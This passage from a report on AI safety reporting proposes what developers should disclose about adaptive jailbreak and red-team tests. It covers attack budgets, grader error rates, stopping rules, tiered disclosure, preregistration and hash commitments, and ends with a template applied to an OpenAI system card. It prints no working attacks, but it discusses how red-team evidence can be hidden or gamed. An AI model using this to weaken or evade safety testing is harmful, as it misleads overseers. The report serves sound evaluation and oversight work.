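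When Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each subject, the average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested but only 0.15 for independence, which covers selection, pay and conflicts of interest. No report stated what would make its results out of date. The checklist is less helpful on the attack itself. It refers evaluators to specialist guidance on methods and has no question about the number of attempts, the stopping rule or the grader's error rate, so a red team could answer every question and still publish a success rate that readers can't interpret.

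EvalEval built its Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, for benchmarks. The software collects what is public about a result and shows readers what is missing, including the settings needed to rerun the test and whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. EvalEval found 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. The cards' field for a link to a test plan registered in advance was empty throughout the collection.

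*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out the minimum to disclose about any evaluation: its purpose, its method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. ISED also wants evaluators to publish the prompt and version of any model used as a grader, and to explain to what extent people checked its grades. OpenAI has disclosed neither for its jailbreak tests of Astra.

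The advice closest to adaptive testing is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, which concerns safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence from red-teaming and other tests, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Starting with a requirement gives readers something to judge the results against. UK AISI later worked through an example in which a hypothetical developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. Readers could not make that estimate from a system card that omits how much effort the testers spent.

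The most detailed advice covers tests other than red-teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, covers only automated evaluations in its best-practice document and explicitly excludes red-teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft American standard until March 2026, is similarly narrow. Some of the International Network's recommendations, such as documenting each change to the test and its effect on the results, would still improve a red-team report.

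| Proposal | Written for | Most useful fields for an adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | All evaluations, including red-teaming | Testers' expertise, access, time, pay and conflicts of interest |
| Evaluation Cards | Benchmarks | Settings, source of the result, plan registered in advance |
| ISED | All evaluations | Purpose, version, grader, human checks on the grader |
| UK AISI | Safeguards against misuse | What the safeguards must prevent, against whom, plan for reassessment |
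| International Network | Automated evaluations, excluding red-teaming | Whether safeguards were on, log of changes, grader's agreement with people |

Audit Cards and the Canadian advice have the widest scope, but both give little detail on attack budgets and stopping rules. Those details matter less for a benchmark that asks each model each question once.

### What could an attacker do with the information?

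The strongest reason to withhold information is that it would help an attacker. A working jailbreak prompt would, because anyone could copy it, and so would a program that turns ordinary harmful requests into jailbreaks.

Disclosing the number of attempts gives an attacker little help. Someone who learns that testers made 200 attempts at each goal still has no attack. If a card showed that successes began only after 50 attempts, an attacker would know not to give up at 40, but extra attempts take little effort and a determined attacker would probably make them anyway. The same applies to hours, conversation turns and the size of the red team.

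Results for particular kinds of harm are harder to classify. If a model resists biology attacks but often helps with explosives, publishing both rates shows attackers where to concentrate. The consortium MLCommons faced this problem when it tested eight downloadable models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how much each model's overall safety fell under attack and how the models did as a group on each kind of harm, but not how each model did on each kind. FAR.AI, by contrast, published the estimated price of a jailbreak for each model in each domain.

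The difference is partly justified. FAR.AI's targets included models that run on a company's own servers, where the company can fix a weakness, whereas nobody can fix the copies of a downloadable model that people already have. But Maple and colleagues also had a reason unrelated to danger for withholding their detailed results. They couldn't give reliable margins of error, because their grader made more errors than they had aimed for and they had only 24 base requests for each kind of harm. They plan to publish most of those results once they can give reliable margins.

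Maple and colleagues don't expect to publish results for each model on indiscriminate weapons, where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and attackers mainly lack knowledge. Child sexual exploitation seemed at least as sensitive, but they expect to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts advised that the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. A frightening subject alone doesn't justify secrecy, because the decision depends on who could use a particular fact and what they could do with it.

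### Spoiled tests, trade secrets and the cost of writing it down

Publishing test material can also ruin the test. If a developer trains a model on the prompts, the model may pass without becoming any safer. ISED recommends holding back a large share of any test set, because developers can use even a few published questions to generate similar ones for training. This is a good reason to keep fixed prompts and automated attackers private, but not to hide how many attempts the attackers made or how often the grader was wrong.

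Every card should disclose whether the company trained the model against the same attacker that later tested it. Keeping a test secret doesn't stop the company that runs it from training on it, as OpenAI did with its automated attacker GPT-Red.

Companies have commercial secrets to protect as well. A detailed description of a filter, or of how a company trained its automated attacker, could save a competitor months of work. Publishing a budget would reveal much less. OpenAI has already disclosed that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, so the amount of computing power isn't always too sensitive to publish. A company might reasonably keep a tester's fee private, but it can still say whether it paid the tester and whether payment depended on the result.

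It is harder to decide how much of the grader to disclose, and the advice conflicts. ISED wants the grading prompt to be public, at least where this wouldn't help malicious users. Maple and colleagues publish their grading rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation, and the grader's measured error rates, but show the grading prompts, the models used and the decision thresholds only to authorised reviewers. Their approach is better for jailbreak tests, because a developer with a complete copy of the grader could train a model to satisfy it, and testers can still publish error rates without releasing the grader.

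Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting takes time, especially for small organisations. An evaluation developer at an AI company told them that resources, including time, are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. Frequent releases add to the burden. OpenAI published cards or updates for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and the GPT-6.2 models within 11 weeks.

Most of the facts missing from system cards are already in the test logs. Software can count attempts and turns and record the model version. Checking the grader takes more work. If somebody needs three minutes to label an answer, a sample of 600 takes 30 hours, and specialist biology answers would take much longer. Attacking a model again after a fix may take longer still. A company under pressure might reasonably decide not to do either before release, but the card should then state that nobody checked the grader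 or repeated the attacks, because adding that statement takes almost no time.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Disclosure can be partial. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides information from biology tests, including red-teaming, among three audiences.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
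| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, broad methods, participants' expertise, models tested, safe examples, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods and results, techniques used to enhance the model |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who must deal with the risk | Specific weaknesses, training data, private datasets |

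A threat model here is a detailed account of how somebody might cause harm. Information moves to a tier with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't cause harm. Even so, the Forum's public tier includes a good deal that system cards often leave out, such as the expertise of human red-teamers and their experience with the model. Because the brief reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies, it is hard for a member to argue that such facts are generally too dangerous to publish.

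The Forum has no separate entry for the attack budget. The closest is "model enhancements", the techniques testers use to get more out of a model. The Forum puts these in the second tier because its experts disagreed, and many of them wanted the techniques to be public. In a footnote, it suggests, as a compromise, that evaluators publish the hours they spent on enhancement and share the details only with trusted networks. The same compromise would suit red-teaming.

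The Forum suggests that a company could share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A system card could therefore describe an old attack once it no longer works on any model in use, since a jailbreak that the company has fixed in its own model may still work on a competitor's.

Some entries can change tier depending on the result. For instance, if a test reveals that a model is especially vulnerable, the Forum advises against naming the model unless it is already public or the findings wouldn't significantly increase the risk. This is sensible in a single case, but if companies regularly publish their good results and withhold the bad ones, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Readers may also learn to treat every blank as bad news, which would reveal some of what the company wanted to hide.

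A company can avoid both problems by deciding what to publish before it sees the results. Maple and colleagues withheld the detailed results for all eight models and all eleven kinds of harm, so readers can't infer anything about a particular model or harm from the omission. For a system card, the company could decide in advance to publish the overall rate for each domain and share the results for individual goals only with reviewers.

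The Forum also reports that some experts argue evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. The equivalent claim in red-teaming is that nobody found a successful attack. Testers who make this claim have no working attack to leak, and the claim depends entirely on how hard they tried. A company therefore has the weakest excuse for omitting the testing budget when it reports no successful attacks, which is also when readers most need to know it.

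### How to vouch for what stays private

An outside reviewer can examine the withheld material and publish a statement about it. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should depend on retained evidence and independent review, not only on a developer's word. They keep the prompts, answers, human labels and scores for authorised reviewers. An MLCommons member organisation has already reviewed how they built the attacks, although a member is not completely independent. Anthropic promised a similar review of its redactions to the Mythos Preview risk analysis.

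This method needs no new technology, and a good reader can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. But the reader sees only what the company hands over, and might vouch in good faith for a record that leaves out some of the company's campaigns. The reader may also want the company to hire them again. And the public learns very little from a statement that the redactions were "appropriate". The reader could more usefully state whether the company confirmed in writing that the files were complete, how many verdicts the reader regraded, and whether the hidden material would change the card's conclusion.

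Fixing the test plan in advance, which researchers call preregistration, limits a company's freedom to choose the most flattering result. The International Network considers it best practice and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before testers start work on the model. McCaslin and colleagues include a line in their reporting template for whether the company preregistered its threshold.

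A company can fix the goals, the budget, the grader, the counting method and the stopping rule in advance, even though nobody can list an adaptive attacker's prompts beforehand. The company could then no longer choose among several success rates from the same data, as the cipher experiment with Mistral-7B would have allowed. It can also decide in advance what result would delay the release, which is much easier to do honestly before the launch date is at stake.

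A company could still register a plan that is too easy, by privately trying several attackers and choosing the weakest. A strict plan can also make the testing worse if it stops red-teamers from pursuing a promising new method they discover on the last day. The company could let them pursue it and report what they found separately from the planned result. Registration also works only if outsiders can see that a plan exists. Otherwise, a company could abandon a campaign that was going badly and never mention it.

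**A cryptographic commitment** lets a company prove later that it hasn't altered a file. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long file from its string. Before release, a company could publish the string for its complete attack log. It could then reveal the log two years later, when the attacks no longer mattered. Anyone could recompute the string to confirm that the log was the original.

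If the file's contents are easy to guess, the company has to add a long random number to the file before computing the string. Suppose the file contains only the number of successful attacks, between 0 and 1,000. Without the random number, a reader could compute the string for each of the 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched.

Commitments also make spot checks more reliable. If a company commits to 10,000 graded transcripts, a reviewer can then choose 300 at random, and the company can't quietly correct them before handing them over. If the company recorded the wrong verdict on 1 per cent of the transcripts, the reviewer would have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one wrong verdict.

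*Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ambitious plan. A company would publish a hash of each model in use, so that customers could tell when it had changed a model without renaming it. It would run the system card's tests inside a "trusted execution environment", hardware that can certify what ran on it, and record the complete transcripts. It would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow and release it on a schedule agreed in advance, for instance once public models were at least as capable on every risk being tracked. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model had produced a particular answer without revealing the model.

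Replaying a test exactly would be difficult because the model must give the same answer to the same input every time. The International Network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, partly because of how the provider groups requests together. A secure record also covers only the tests that the company chose to record. Cryptography can prove that a log is unaltered and that a certain model produced it, but it can't prove that the attackers were skilled, that the grader was right, or that no worse result exists elsewhere.

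For most system cards, a named outside reader and a short plan registered in advance would probably achieve more than an elaborate cryptographic system. Still, publishing a hash of the log takes almost no effort and would make the reader's job easier.

### A one-page template for adaptive tests

The template below, this report's own synthesis, sorts the eight facts a reader needs into the Forum's three tiers and adds some fields from the other proposals. A company would complete one copy for each adaptive test.

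| Fact | Public | Trusted reviewers | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and safeguards | Exact version; safeguards that were on; differences from the released product | How each safeguard works | Weaknesses not yet fixed |
| 2. Goal | Kinds of harm; number of goals; one harmless or redacted example | Full threat model and most goals | Goals that contain dangerous details |
| 3. Attacker | Number and expertise of people, or type of program; access; pay; summary of instructions; any use in training the model; success against an older model | Full instructions and contract terms | The attacking program |
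| 4. Methods | Broad types of attack tried; known types left out | Detailed methods and settings | Working prompts and code |
| 5. Budget | Attempts per goal; turns per attempt; hours; computing power; whether attackers could learn from earlier attempts | Breakdown by tester, goal and model version | Nothing |
| 6. Grader | Who or what graded; definition of success; share of real successes caught; false alarm rate; size of the sample checked | Grading prompt, thresholds and labelled sample | Dangerous answer keys |
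| 7. Stopping rule and tally | Reason for stopping; goals broken at each budget; number of campaigns, including any left out; result that would have delayed release | Results for each goal; full logs | Transcripts of working attacks |
| 8. Changes | Type of fix; whether new attacks followed; their budget and result | Details of the fix and the retest | Attacks that still work |

If a company moves something out of the public column, it should give the reason and name whoever has seen it. If it didn't do something, it should write "not done".

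OpenAI's description of its multi-turn jailbreak test in the September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card was one of the better descriptions that year, so it is a fair case for trying out the template. The next table shows how much of the public column a reader can fill in from that description and OpenAI's general account of its safety work.

| Fact | What OpenAI's text provides | **Cannot be filled from that text** |
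|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, without production safeguards | **Exact version** |
| 2. Goal | "Harmful requests" | **Kinds of harm; number of goals; an example** |
| 3. Attacker | Attackers from internal red-teaming exercises, kept out of Astra's training; comparison with earlier models | **Access; instructions** |
| 4. Methods | Probing the model and changing strategy over several turns | **Types of attack tried or left out** |
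| 5. Budget | Number of attempts, shown in a chart | **Turns per attempt; computing power; whether attackers learned from earlier attempts** |
| 6. Grader | Whether an answer could meaningfully help with a harmful request | **Who or what graded; cut-off for an unsafe answer; error rates; sample checked** |
| 7. Stopping rule and tally | One unsafe answer counts as a failure; pass rates in a chart | **Counts behind the rates; any campaigns left out; result that would have delayed release** |
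| 8. Changes | A general programme of fixes and further attacks | **Changes made because of this test; result of any retest** |

A reader can fill in only part of each row. The missing entries all belong in the public column, and none would give an attacker a working prompt.

These details would not take up much space either. OpenAI could have written something like this (the figures are invented): "Attackers tried each of 200 requests about biology, cybersecurity and violence up to 50 times. Each attempt lasted at most 20 turns, and attackers kept notes between attempts. A separate model graded the answers. On 600 answers that specialists had labelled, it caught 92 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the safe ones." Those 60 words would fill most of the gaps in the goal, budget and grader rows.

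### Would companies just tick the boxes?

A company could complete every field and still have run a poor test, but readers could at least see how weak it was. An entry that looks impressive but means little is more worrying. An attacker credited with a million attempts, for example, may have sent the same useless prompt each time. The template therefore includes the attacker's success against an older model. If the attacker has never broken any model, its failure against the new one is only weak evidence that the new model is robust.

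Numbers also make better entries than ticks. A company could truthfully tick "grader validated" after checking ten obvious refusals. If it has to report the sample size and the share of real successes the grader caught, readers will notice when the sample contained no real successes. FAR.AI disclosed that its checks on its grader had this gap for the strongest models.

EvalEval makes a more practical objection to forms. People who have already written a system card must enter the same information again, and evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. The best answer is to have the testing software fill in whatever it can, such as the version, attempts, turns and computing power. Staff would then write only the parts that need judgement, like the definition of success and the reason for stopping.

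ISED warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For example, a form that accepted only a count of prompts might lead companies to choose the tests that were easiest to count.

Like a legal requirement, the template should therefore specify the questions but let companies choose the units. A company that changes units could report results in both the old and new units for one release, so that readers can compare the two models. Staufer and colleagues similarly call their checklist a flexible guide, and the UK institute expects to update its principles as the field develops.
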